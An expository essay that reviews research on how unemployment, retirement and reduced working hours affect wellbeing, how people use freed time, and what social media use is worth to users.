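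Someone without a job can still exercise, learn the piano and bring up children. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if technology made these efforts unnecessary too, because a pill kept people fit, a device gave them a pianist's skill and a machine was better with children. He calls this deep redundancy, and calls merely having no job shallow redundancy. He thinks people would still have pleasure, rich experience, activities they enjoy for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and purposes that depend on other people. For example, if a grandmother wants her grandson to write her a song, a machine can't do it for him.

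All three can accept that people need structure, company and purpose, but they disagree with Jahoda's view that only a job can provide enough of these. The psychologist Timothy Ballard, writing in the discussion of Keynes by Kaplan and colleagues, also disagrees with it. He thinks people are built to find effort rewarding, but that unpaid work, hobbies and family life can give them the same benefits as a job. According to *Which theory is best?*, a review of theories about unemployment and health, an older study in Brighton by Ian Miles found that unemployed men who had more of Jahoda's five benefits in their lives felt much better than those who had fewer. The men who felt better were getting structure or company from something other than a job.

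### What people lose when they lose a job

Unemployed people have worse mental health than people with jobs, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. They usually state it in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. The average unemployed person has worse mental health than about 58 percent of people with jobs if the gap is 0.2, and 69 percent if it is 0.5.

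In 2009 the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 237 studies that compared the mental health of employed and unemployed people at a single moment. The studies covered 458,820 people, according to *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, and the gap between the two groups was 0.54. But in studies that followed people as they lost their jobs, Paul and Moser found that mental health worsened by only 0.19. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, found the same 0.19 across 38 studies that followed people over time, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.30. Finding a new job improved mental health by 0.19 to 0.27. They rated the certainty of all this evidence as low.

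The gap is larger when measured at a single moment partly because people in poor mental health are more likely to become unemployed. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies and found preliminary evidence that unemployment and poor mental health each cause the other. It also found that the harm grows the longer people are out of work, so 0.19 may understate the harm to people who never expect to work again.

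Paul and colleagues tested Jahoda's explanation of this harm with 106 studies. They measured how much less of each benefit unemployed people have, and how closely each benefit goes with good mental health when the others are equal. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of how much each loss matters:

| What a job provides | Gap between employed and unemployed | Link with mental health | Gap × link |
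|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money | 0.73 | 0.195 | 0.14 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.126 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.149 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.160 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.026 | 0.01 |

(In standard deviations. The last column is calculated from the figures of Paul and colleagues.)

Money and status account for more than half of the total, and time structure and purpose for about a third. This partly supports Jahoda, but depression may itself make people feel useless and their days seem shapeless, so poor mental health is probably the cause of some of these links rather than the result. Together the six items explain only 19 percent of the differences in people's mental health.

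Researchers have also tried to separate the loss of money from the loss of work. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a review, includes a study of 11,909 Belgian adults from 1992 to 1999, in which depression rose when people came under financial strain but not when they became unemployed. It also includes two studies of older Americans. In one, of 6,867 people, those who lost their jobs because a business closed did not become more depressed. In the other, 209 people who had lost jobs against their will became more depressed than 2,907 who kept theirs. The study of business closures is better evidence of cause and effect, because a business that closes lays off workers whether or not they were already depressed.

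If lost income were the only reason unemployment harms people, generous unemployment benefits should reduce the harm. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, a 2005 meta-analysis, found that they did not. But Gedikli and colleagues point out that it included too few studies to test this well.

### People who stop working with an income

Retired people provide a better test, because they have stopped working but usually still have an income and some respect. Paul and colleagues found that retirees have much less of Jahoda's five benefits than people with jobs, with an overall gap of 0.70. The gap is largest for social contact (1.05) and activity (0.97), but small for status (0.16). Retirees are also much better off financially than the unemployed.

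Retirement doesn't make most people unhappy if they choose it, which suggests that they need the five benefits less than Jahoda thought. Bonsang and Klein (2012), in *Retirement and subjective well-being*, followed people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. Those who retired voluntarily became happier with their free time and less happy with their income, and their satisfaction with life as a whole hardly changed. Those who had to retire became less satisfied with life.

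The clearest evidence about status comes from people who were unemployed just before they retired. They have no job before or after retiring, and their days need not change much. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found in the same German survey that these people became substantially more satisfied with life when they retired, probably because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If so, much of the pain of their unemployment came from failing to do what others expected.

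Retirees are still an imperfect guide to a world without work. Most of them have worked for decades and feel they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old with the same pension would have no career to look back on.

Lottery winners can be young, and they win by chance. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

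These results show that money has a modest lasting benefit, but they are little help in understanding life without work, because most winners keep working. In another study of Swedish lotteries, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1 percent of the prize, or roughly $1,100 a year for someone who won $100,000. Perhaps winners valued their jobs for more than the pay, as Jahoda would expect, but $100,000 is also far too little to live on for the rest of one's life.

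### How few hours are enough

If people do need paid work, they may not need much of it. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest amount that protects mental health. They used data on 84,993 people of working age from a British survey that followed the same people between 2009 and 2018. By comparing each person with themselves at other times, they avoided confusing the effects of work with lasting differences between people. They also allowed for changes in health, family and household income.

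The researchers measured mental health with a standard questionnaire about symptoms such as anxiety and poor sleep, scored from 0 to 36. When unemployed men took jobs of eight hours a week or less, their scores improved by 1.1 points. The gain was 0.9 points for unemployed women and 0.8 for women who had not been looking for work. Men who had not been looking for work, many of them probably ill, showed no clear gain until they worked more than 32 hours a week. In most groups, people working one day a week did about as well as people working five or six.

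The result fits Keynes's idea of sharing out a little work among everyone. It is harder to reconcile with the view that people need a job to fill and organize their time, since someone who works only on Mondays still has six days free. Status is a better explanation, because someone with even a small job is no longer unemployed. Or perhaps people need only a small dose of the benefits Jahoda described, as with a vitamin.

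People who work one day a week may also differ from those who would have to. Some take a small job because they are already recovering from a bad period, which would make the job look more helpful than it was. Others choose short hours, and *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-Being and Mental Health*, a paper from the same project, reports that they often say they want freedom and autonomy. An eight-hour-a-week job might also confer less status if the government allotted one to everybody.

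### If nobody else worked either

Most of the people in these studies lived among others who had jobs, so they could feel a shame about being unemployed that nobody would feel if nobody had a job. Most people in Marienthal were unemployed, and Jahoda and colleagues thought this made unemployment easier to bear. They suspected that unemployed people who could compare themselves with working neighbors would fall into despair at a higher income than people in Marienthal did. Later research partly supports this, since it finds that unemployment hurts more in places where people feel strongly that everyone should work.

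The evidence is mixed, however. The 2005 meta-analysis found that unemployment did about as much harm where many people were unemployed as where few were, though this finding also rested on few studies. In the United States in 2020, the pandemic put millions out of work at the same time, through no fault of their own, and the government paid unusually large benefits. Even so, *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion* reports that workers who had lost their jobs were less happy than those who had kept them, by about a third of a standard deviation. But those who had lost their jobs were also living through a pandemic without knowing when they would work again, and most other people still had jobs.

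Company would be easier to find if everyone were free at the same time, as it already is on weekends, but a sense of purpose might be harder. A retired man who coaches a youth team today is useful partly because the children's parents are at work. If the parents were free too, and a machine coached better than any of them, he would face the problem Bostrom describes.

In 2020, the British government paid most of the wages of furloughed employees, whose firms had nothing for them to do. This came close to separating having a job from doing work. Burchell, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Cut Hours, Not People* that furloughed employees had better mental health than people with no job. They weren't working, but they had an income, and they also had an employer and a job to return to, which a permanent end to work would take away.

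Better evidence would come from a whole community that stopped working for good and kept its income. Something like this happens when a mine closes and the owner or the state pensions off everyone at close to their old pay. Researchers could follow all the miners, especially the young ones, for ten years and compare them with miners in a similar town whose mine stayed open.

Researchers could test which losses from unemployment matter by paying some unemployed people their old wage, giving others an unpaid role with fixed hours and colleagues, and giving a third group both. If the wage alone restored wellbeing, people would not need Jahoda's five benefits very much. If the unpaid role helped as much as a job usually does, she would be right about what people need but wrong that they must get it from paid work.

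## What people do when hours are suddenly freed

Whole communities rarely stop working for good and keep their income, but people quite often gain a few hours a week all at once. This happens when a government shortens the legal working week, a recession cuts shifts, or an employer lets staff work from home. If diaries exist from before and after the change, researchers can see what people did with the extra time.

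Long trends show less clearly how people use freed time, because too much else changes. Suppose an American woman in 2003 did less laundry than her mother did in 1965 and watched more television. She may have watched more because she had a free hour, because the programs were better, or because she was richer. Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh (2011) argue in *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* that household technology and pay keep changing along with working hours, so nobody can tell from history alone how people would respond to a cut in work. When an outside event cuts hours within a few years, other things have less time to change.

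The **marginal share** of an activity is the part of each freed hour that goes to it. If a man's paid work falls by 60 minutes a day and he sleeps 15 minutes more, the marginal share of sleep is 25 percent. The shares of all activities add up to 100 percent, and an activity's share is negative if he spends less time on it. Marginal shares can differ a lot from average shares. Americans spend half of their leisure watching television, but they might spend much more or much less than half of an additional free hour that way.

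### Shorter legal weeks

Japan cut its standard working week from 48 hours to 46 in 1988, 44 in 1991 and 40 in 1994, with exemptions for some industries and small firms until 1997. Korea cut its week from 44 hours to 40, starting with its largest workplaces in 2004 and reaching those with 20 employees by 2008. Employers in both countries could still ask for longer hours but had to pay extra for them. Lee and colleagues chose these two countries because both had run large diary surveys shortly before and after the change.

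In both countries, adults did an average of 37 minutes less paid work a day after the change, weekends included. These figures include people without jobs and count commuting and studying as work. Adjusting for changes in age and education halves the fall to about 18 minutes a day, or just over two hours a week. Japanese unemployment also rose, from 2.8 percent in 1986 to 5.0 percent in 2001, so lost jobs may explain some of the decline. But the largest daily falls came on Saturdays, when Japanese men worked over an hour less and Korean men nearly two hours less. This suggests that the law reduced working time, since an employer who must cut hours saves more by closing for a day than by sending everyone home slightly early.

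In Japan, about 60 percent of the freed time went to leisure, 33 percent to sleep, meals and personal care, and only 7 percent to home production and child care. Television, radio and reading, which the survey counted together, took eight of the 18 minutes. Men's home production rose by about nine minutes a day and women's fell by seven, but men's had already been rising at about that rate before the law changed.

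The Korean figures are much harder to believe. Time spent on sleep, meals and personal care rose by 44 minutes a day, more than twice the time freed, while leisure and home production both fell. Washing and grooming made up the largest part of the rise, and sleep only three minutes. After adjustment for age and education, Korean women's paid work did not fall, yet their time on personal care rose by as much as men's, so the shorter week is very unlikely to have caused most of the increase. Changes in the survey may explain part of it, since the number of activity codes grew from 125 to 144 and the 2009 survey added diaries from March.

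These averages include many people whom the laws did not affect. *A Gift of Time* (Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh, 2012) therefore estimated how likely people of each age, sex and level of education were to be working the hours that the law made more expensive. In Japan, the groups most likely to be affected changed the most, and the same test showed no such pattern in the decade before the reform or the decade after. The estimates imply that a Japanese worker certain to be affected worked almost five hours a week less. On Saturdays, such workers spent most of the freed time on leisure and about a tenth on home production.

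The same calculation for Korea gives a fall of 25 hours a week, but the law shortened the standard week by only four, so those groups must have differed in some other way. Much of their freed time seems to have gone to home production, which contradicts the Korean averages. There was at most slight evidence in either country that husbands and wives shared the gain, for example by one doing more housework so the other could rest.

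France has also shortened its legal workweek, but Lee and colleagues could not use it as a case. They considered the changes small and not always permanent, and they had no suitable time-use diaries from before and after. A French study of the reform looked at whether workers' spouses changed their own paid hours, so it doesn't show how anyone used the time off.

Recent trials of a four-day week have a similar gap. The organizers have mostly asked about stress, health and satisfaction rather than collecting full diaries before and after, so the trials provide little evidence about marginal shares. Participating firms ask staff to do the same work in less time, and because they volunteer, they may be the ones where a day off causes the least trouble. Japan's reform is probably a better guide to how a whole country would use an extra day off, because it cut Saturday work for people who had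 not individually asked for it.

### Hours lost in the Great Recession

*Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) uses American diaries collected from 76,203 people aged 18 to 65 between 2003 and 2010. This period includes the recession of 2008 and 2009, when many people lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

Aguiar and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the working hours lost in the recession to home production and 51 percent to leisure, after extending earlier trends to 2010. A simple before-and-after comparison is misleading because home production had already been falling for years, by nearly two hours a week for women and almost one for men between 2003 and 2008. If it would otherwise have kept falling, people did more housework than they would have done without the recession, even though the average hardly changed. Between 2006–8 and 2009–10, paid work fell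 by an average of 2.1 hours a week and leisure rose by 1.7 hours, so without the adjustment for earlier trends, leisure would seem to account for 80 percent of the lost hours and housework for almost none.

Their main method avoids guessing how trends would have continued. They compared states, asking how much more home production rose where paid work fell further. By this method, the lost hours went roughly as follows:

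- **Home production:** 30 percent, including 13 percent on cooking, cleaning and laundry and 8 percent on shopping.
- **Child care:** 5 percent.
- **Sleep and television:** about 30 percent, most of it sleep.
- **Other leisure, including meals:** about 20 percent.
- **Education, health care and civic activities:** about 12 percent.

Job search took up about 1 percent of the lost work hours in this version of the paper, and between 2 and 6 percent in the published one, *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013). Time spent socializing did not rise significantly. Women put 24 percent of their lost hours into sleep, compared with 12 percent for men, and 13 percent into cooking and cleaning, compared with 7 percent for men. Men put about 6 percent into education, and women put in none.

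The shares also changed with the economy. In the calmer years from 2005 to 2008, people put 23 percent of their lost hours into home production and 59 percent into leisure. In the recession, the figures were 38 and 43 percent. People may cook and repair more when money is short, but different kinds of people may also have lost work in the two periods. The state averages can't separate these explanations.

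The estimates do not prove that losing work caused the other changes. A woman who leaves her job to look after her father appears in the data as someone who spent her freed hours on care, although she gave up work to provide it. Other methods give very different answers. Michael Burda and Daniel Hamermesh used diaries from 2003 to 2006 to compare places with temporarily high and low unemployment, and estimated that about 75 percent of lost hours went to home production. Aguiar and colleagues' method has the advantage of removing lasting differences between places.

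### Time saved by not commuting

People who work from home save time without losing pay. For *Time Savings when Working from Home* (2023), Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues surveyed full-time workers in 27 countries in 2021 and early 2022. The almost 19,000 who had worked mainly from home at some point in the pandemic saved an average of 72 minutes a day by not commuting. National averages ranged from 51 minutes in Serbia to 102 in China.

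The survey asked these people to divide the saved time among six uses. On average, they said 40 percent went to their main job or a second one, 34 percent to leisure, 11 percent to caring for children or other relatives, and the remaining 15 percent to chores, home improvement and shopping. Germans gave 31 percent to work and 46 percent to leisure, while people in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan gave 53 percent to work. Women living with a child under 14 gave about 11 minutes a day more to care than other women, and men living with one about 10 minutes more than other men. The six uses did not include sleep, so anyone who got up later had to choose something else.

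American diaries cast doubt on the estimate that people give 40 percent of their saved commuting time to work. In *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?*, Pabilonia and Vernon (2026) compared days when employees worked only at home with days when they worked only on site. In 2023–24, working at home saved about 55 minutes of commuting a day. Americans in Aksoy and colleagues' survey reported giving 42 percent of their saved time to their jobs, which would be about 23 minutes a day. But in the diaries, women did the same amount of paid work on both kinds of day, and men did almost 20 minutes less on days at home.

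The two studies cover different years, and people may have worked more at home during the pandemic. People may also overestimate how much they work at home. In the diaries, days worked at home ended about half an hour later than days on site and had more breaks, which could make a day of the same length feel longer.

On days when they worked from home, men had about 1.2 more hours for other things, including the time freed by shorter paid hours. They spent about a quarter of this on home production and care and the rest on leisure and sleep. Women had about 0.8 more hours and spent half of that on home production and care. This difference between men and women is uncertain. Among people who worked partly at home and partly on site, both men and women spent most of the time they saved on home production and care.

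Pabilonia and Vernon also found that much of the extra housework had only moved from one day to another. Over the whole week, people who worked from home did no more home production and care than people who worked on site, so they must have done less on their days off. Looking only at workdays would therefore make it seem that working from home makes people do more housework. Men who worked entirely from home still had half an hour more leisure a day than other men, much of it in front of a screen, while women who worked entirely from home had no more leisure than other women.

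On days when they worked from home in 2023–24, parents also spent two to three more hours looking after a child while doing something else, such as working. Working from home can therefore give a child more time with a parent without using any of the saved commuting time.

People who work from home are better educated and better paid than others, and many chose jobs that allow it. Pabilonia and Vernon adjusted for education, occupation and family, but they couldn't adjust for everything that makes someone want to work at home.

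### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment in which the research organization OpenResearch gave people money and let them decide whether to work less. The program paid 1,000 randomly chosen people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

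The people who received $1,000 worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, a fall of roughly 5 percent, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Most of the fall came from fewer people having jobs, rather than from workers shortening their week. Many low-paid jobs may not allow a shorter week, as Lachowska and colleagues' payroll records also suggest.

Participants recorded their days in a phone app. Leisure took the largest part of the freed time, followed by travel other than commuting and other activities. This split is imprecise because there were only 1.4 hours to divide, and neither solitary leisure nor leisure with other people rose by a statistically significant amount. However, Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in child care, exercise, job searching and self-improvement. Participants also reported better wellbeing in the first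 year, but by the second year they were back at the comparison group's level.

The results for parents are harder to interpret. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that single parents worked 2.8 hours a week less than single parents in the comparison group, while the effect on everyone else was not statistically significant. But in the phone diaries, people without children at home seem to have cut their work more than people with children did. Both results could be true if parents with partners hardly changed their hours, but estimates for small groups are often unreliable. Either way, parents did not spend more time on child care.

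Three years may be too short to show what people would do with a permanent income. Someone who knows the payments will stop has a reason to keep a job, and participants did look harder for work in the final year. The first year also overlapped with the pandemic, when there was less to do outside the home.

### The cases compared

| Case | Time freed | Income kept? | Chosen? | Work or job search | Home production and care | Sleep and personal care | Leisure |
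|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, shorter legal week | 2.1 hours a week | Unclear | No | – | 7% | 33% | 60%, mostly television, radio and reading |
| Korea, shorter legal week | 2.1 hours a week | Unclear | No | – | None | All | None |
| US, Great Recession | 2.1 hours a week | No | Mostly not | 1% | 35%, including 5% child care | Over 20%, sleep only | About 30%, including 10% television |
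| 27 countries, working from home | 72 minutes a day | Yes | Partly | 40% | 26%, including 11% care | Not asked | 34% |
| US men, working from home | 1.2 hours a day | Yes | Partly | None | 25% | 75% with leisure | – |
| US women, working from home | 0.8 hours a day | Yes | Partly | None | 50% | 50% with leisure | – |
| US, guaranteed income | 1.4 hours a week | Rose | Yes | None | No rise in child care | Unclear | Largest part |

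(Some shares are calculated from published estimates, and all are approximate. Daily figures are for days worked at home. In the recession, education, health care and civic activities took most of the remainder. For Japan and Korea, household accounts suggest that spending fell in the groups most affected in Japan and rose in Korea.)

Income seems to affect how much of the freed time goes to home production. Americans who lost pay in the recession put about a third of their lost work hours into it, perhaps because cooking a meal is cheaper than buying one. The Japanese spent very little of their freed time on it, and recipients of the guaranteed income mostly took leisure. Working from home does not fit this pattern, since people kept their pay and still did more housework on those days. They were already in the house and could put on a load of washing between meetings, and they did less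 housework at other times.

Child care seems to depend more on where parents are than on how much free time they have. Parents who worked at home spent more time with their children, but parents with a guaranteed income did not. A mother who gives up a Tuesday shift may not see more of her children, because they are at school that day. Women tended to spend more of their freed time on the household than men did, except in Japan, where women reduced their household time.

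The guaranteed income is the only case in which people could choose how much less to work, and they cut back very little. Choice therefore seems to have affected how many hours were freed more than how people used them, although one experiment is weak evidence.

All these changes are also small compared with the forecasts. Going from 38.5 hours a week to Keynes's fifteen would free more than ten times as many hours as any of the weekly averages in the table. Someone short of sleep may well spend the first free hour in bed, but people can only sleep so much, so the twentieth would have to go to something else. Two extra hours a week are also too few for most people to train for a new career or learn the violin.

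Sleep and television took a large part of the freed time wherever researchers measured them well. Socializing gained little in the recession, when people who lost work often had friends who were still working. In Japan, many people began working less on Saturdays at about the same time, so their friends were more likely to be free too. Television, radio and reading still took over 40 percent of the freed time there, which weakens the idea that people watch television mainly for lack of company. However, many of these viewers had been used to working on Saturdays and may have needed the rest.

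## Whether screen time is worth the hours it takes

Interwar critics such as George Cutten and Jay Nash would have called much of the television that people watch in their freed time a waste. If people choose screens freely and know what they are getting, that judgment reflects only the critics' own tastes. But if people use screens for longer than they want to, or only because everyone else does, the hours they spend are a poor measure of how much they benefit.

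### Three ways to judge an hour of television

Suppose a woman watches a detective series for an hour after dinner. An economist will usually judge the hour by her **choice**, reasoning that she must have preferred the series because she could have read a book or phoned a friend. A psychologist may ask about her **momentary feeling**, which is how happy, bored or anxious she was while she watched, or ask for a **life judgment**, such as how satisfied she is with her life as a whole.

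| Measure | Where television ranks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Near the top | Americans give it half of their leisure, over four times as much as they give to socializing |
| Momentary feeling | In the middle | Women felt better watching it than working or looking after children, but worse than when socializing or eating |
| Life judgment | Toward the bottom | People who watch a lot are less satisfied with their lives |

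The evidence on feelings comes from a 2004 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who had 909 employed women in Texas go through the previous day episode by episode and rate how they had felt. The 1985 enjoyment scale was an earlier attempt to measure something similar. The evidence on life satisfaction comes from European surveys that the economists Bruno Frey, Christine Benesch and Alois Stutzer analyzed in 2007. The life satisfaction evidence is the weakest of the three, because loneliness or poor health may lead people to watch more television.

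All three measures can mislead. People sometimes choose things they later regret, and sometimes they choose something only because the friend they would rather see is at work. Few parents enjoy getting up at three in the morning for a crying baby, but most would not want to have left it to cry, so enjoyment does not fully measure whether time was well spent. People's judgments of their lives as a whole barely respond to how they spend an hour, so they are of little use for judging a single evening.

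### What people want to be paid to quit

Most of the evidence that screens are good for people relies on the choices people make. People pay nothing to use Facebook or YouTube, so the national accounts miss most of what users get out of them. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni proposed measuring this value by offering people money to give up a service for a while. They concluded that digital goods had brought large gains in wellbeing that GDP does not count.

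The biggest study of this kind is *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. It offered each a sum between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. Respondents knew the researchers might pick them and carry out the deal, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Eighty-one percent of those offered $5 refused, as did 24 percent of those offered $100. Half would have quit for $31.

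The researchers also showed people lists of services and sums of money and asked which item on each list they valued most and which least. They estimated from the answers that ten services, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, were worth $2.52 trillion a year to Facebook users in the 13 countries, or about 6 percent of those countries' GDP. Poorer people gained more relative to their incomes. Five of the eight authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research.

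Only about a tenth of that total comes from Facebook. Much of the rest comes from tools such as search and maps, which people use to get other things done. Respondents valued Google Search above meeting friends in person, probably because a month without it would make their jobs and errands much harder. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that an evening at a screen is better than one with friends.

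Americans put higher prices on social media. Aral, Benzell and colleagues surveyed 19,923 users for *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) and found average values from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. They estimate that each of the four platforms they studied is worth between $53 billion and $215 billion a year to its American users.

Averages like these can be much higher than what a typical user would accept. In one auction reported in *How much is social media worth?*, people bid the amount they would need to be paid to leave Facebook for a year. The average bid was $1,921 but the median was $100, even after the researchers dropped everyone who declined to bid or asked for more than $50,000. A few people who can't imagine leaving, or who don't take the question seriously, can greatly raise the average.

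If these benefits are real, the forecasters' claim about output was even more accurate than it looks. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2019) estimates that counting the benefits of Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

### What happens when people leave Facebook and Instagram

Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media and then asked how they felt. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which academics ran jointly with Meta before the 2020 American election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the text. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to stop using it for $25 a week.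 A random 27 percent got $150 to stay off for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced quitting.

Afterward, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the answers into one index and measured it in standard deviations, the same unit that studies of unemployment use. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

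These effects are small. A person at the median who left Facebook would move ahead of about 2 in every 100 people. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change was equivalent to 4 people in 100 saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes." Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 on average, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram gained more (0.111), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

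Seven earlier experiments found a larger benefit, averaging 0.11 when more precise studies are given more weight. The largest effect, 0.47, came from a study with only 140 participants. Small studies often produce extreme results by chance, so the 2025 figures are probably more accurate for people who quit alone for a few weeks.

However, these people mostly switched to other phone apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 minutes a day less, and their total time on apps hardly changed. So the experiment mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and it does not show how people would feel if they spent the time outdoors or with friends.

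The switch to other apps also helps explain the prices people ask. Users who returned to Facebook after the first week spent about 51 minutes a day on its phone app, or roughly 25 hours a month. If a month of Facebook is worth $31 to $101, an hour is worth about $1 to $4. That is how much more an hour on Facebook is worth than the next best alternative, which is often another app. People can therefore spend many hours on a product that is only slightly better than the alternatives.

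Money also has small effects on these scales. Among Swedish lottery winners, the effect was only about 0.04 for each $100,000. The two studies measured different things over different periods, so they don't show that leaving Facebook is worth more than $100,000. But measures based on people's choices can differ widely from measures of how they feel. Judging by their choices, typical users value a month of Facebook at tens of dollars, even though they may feel slightly better without it.

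### Habit and temptation

People who ask for money to give up something that makes them feel slightly worse may be using it out of habit, or because they can't resist it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured both. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers grouped together as social media.

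To measure habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of certain apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, so many of those hours were worth less than $2.50 to them. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. If habit played no part, their use should have returned to its old level as soon as the payments ended.

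To measure self-control, the researchers let other participants set daily time limits on their own apps, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89 percent of participants used them, and app use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which someone who always sticks to their plans would have no reason to do.

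The researchers then built a model in which temptation and habit reinforce each other. Suppose a man plans to spend an hour a day on his phone, but temptation adds 20 minutes, and each extra minute today makes him want an extra half-minute tomorrow. Those 20 minutes lead to another 10 the next day, 5 the day after, and so on. With fresh temptation every day, his overuse builds up to 40 minutes a day. Habit doubles the time he never meant to spend, but it would not be a problem alone, since people also form habits of doing things they are glad to do.

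In the model, using values estimated from the experiment, weak self-control made worse by habit accounts for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount was under 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and over 100 for 13 percent. The average is more than twice the 22 minutes that people cut when they could set limits, so it depends partly on the model. The limits probably did not remove all of the temptation, though, because some participants could override them at once and people consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones.

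On this estimate, people would still spend over two-thirds as much time on social media if they could plan it in advance. The researchers put the loss from overuse, by people's own standards, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is about 28 cents per hour of overuse, or $80 a year. That is less than a tenth of what Aral and colleagues' respondents said a single platform was worth to them. So temptation makes hours a bad measure of benefit, but it doesn't show that people would be better off without social media.

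The effects on wellbeing were again small. Wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations among the people paid to cut down, mainly because they could concentrate better. It rose by 0.04 in the group with time limits, which could be due to chance. Neither group showed a clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

The estimate may be out of date, because short videos have become far more popular since 2020. The participants, who were recruited through Facebook advertisements, were also not typical Americans, and adjusting for this raises the estimate. The estimate is also a poor guide to television, which came below smartphones and social media when participants said which activities they did too much or too little of. If people do have less trouble turning off the television, weak self-control would explain less of their television viewing, which takes up most of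 their screen time.

### Why people might pay for everyone to quit

Even people with perfect self-control can end up using something they wish did not exist. Imagine ten friends who arrange their parties on an app. They find the app tiresome, but anyone who leaves it misses the parties. These are the values one of them puts on a month in each situation:

| Situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 |
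| All ten use it | −$5 |
| The other nine use it and she does not | −$30 |

If someone offers to pay one of the ten friends to quit the app while the others stay, she will ask for at least $25, because being left out would take her from −$5 to −$30. All ten would give the same answer, so a researcher who added up their prices would conclude that the app was worth $250 a month to the group. In fact, the group is $50 worse off than if the app did not exist, and each friend would pay up to $5 for all ten to leave together.

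Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among American college students. In 2023 they asked users of TikTok and Instagram about giving up the platform for four weeks in three different situations:

| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to quit when other students at the university have also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
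| Amount they would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to be off it | $24 | $6 |

The first and third rows together give the cost of being left out. A TikTok user who would pay $24 for nobody to have it, but wants $55 to leave alone, values four weeks as the only one without TikTok at $79 less than four weeks in which nobody has it. For Instagram the difference is $53. This fits the students' own reasons for staying. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that the most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76 percent of Instagram users and 40 percent of TikTok users named as their main motive.

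To check that students weren't simply hostile to technology companies, the researchers asked other students the same questions about map apps. Only 5 percent of them said they would prefer a world without the apps. The difference makes sense because people don't feel left out when others use map apps.

Two ways of measuring whether users are trapped rank TikTok and Instagram in opposite order, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Willingness to pay gives stronger evidence of a trap for TikTok. Among users, 60 percent would have paid something for everyone to be off TikTok, compared with 46 percent for Instagram, and the average amount for Instagram was only $6. But when the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 percent said yes for TikTok and 57 percent for Instagram.

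The results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. These students were also unusual, because around half of the users who started the survey refused to join a study that might require them to quit. Those who refused probably liked the platforms more, although 39 percent of them said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The students never saw a platform disappear. The researchers told them that everyone would quit only if two-thirds of their university joined the study, and students asked about Instagram put the chance of this at 45 percent.

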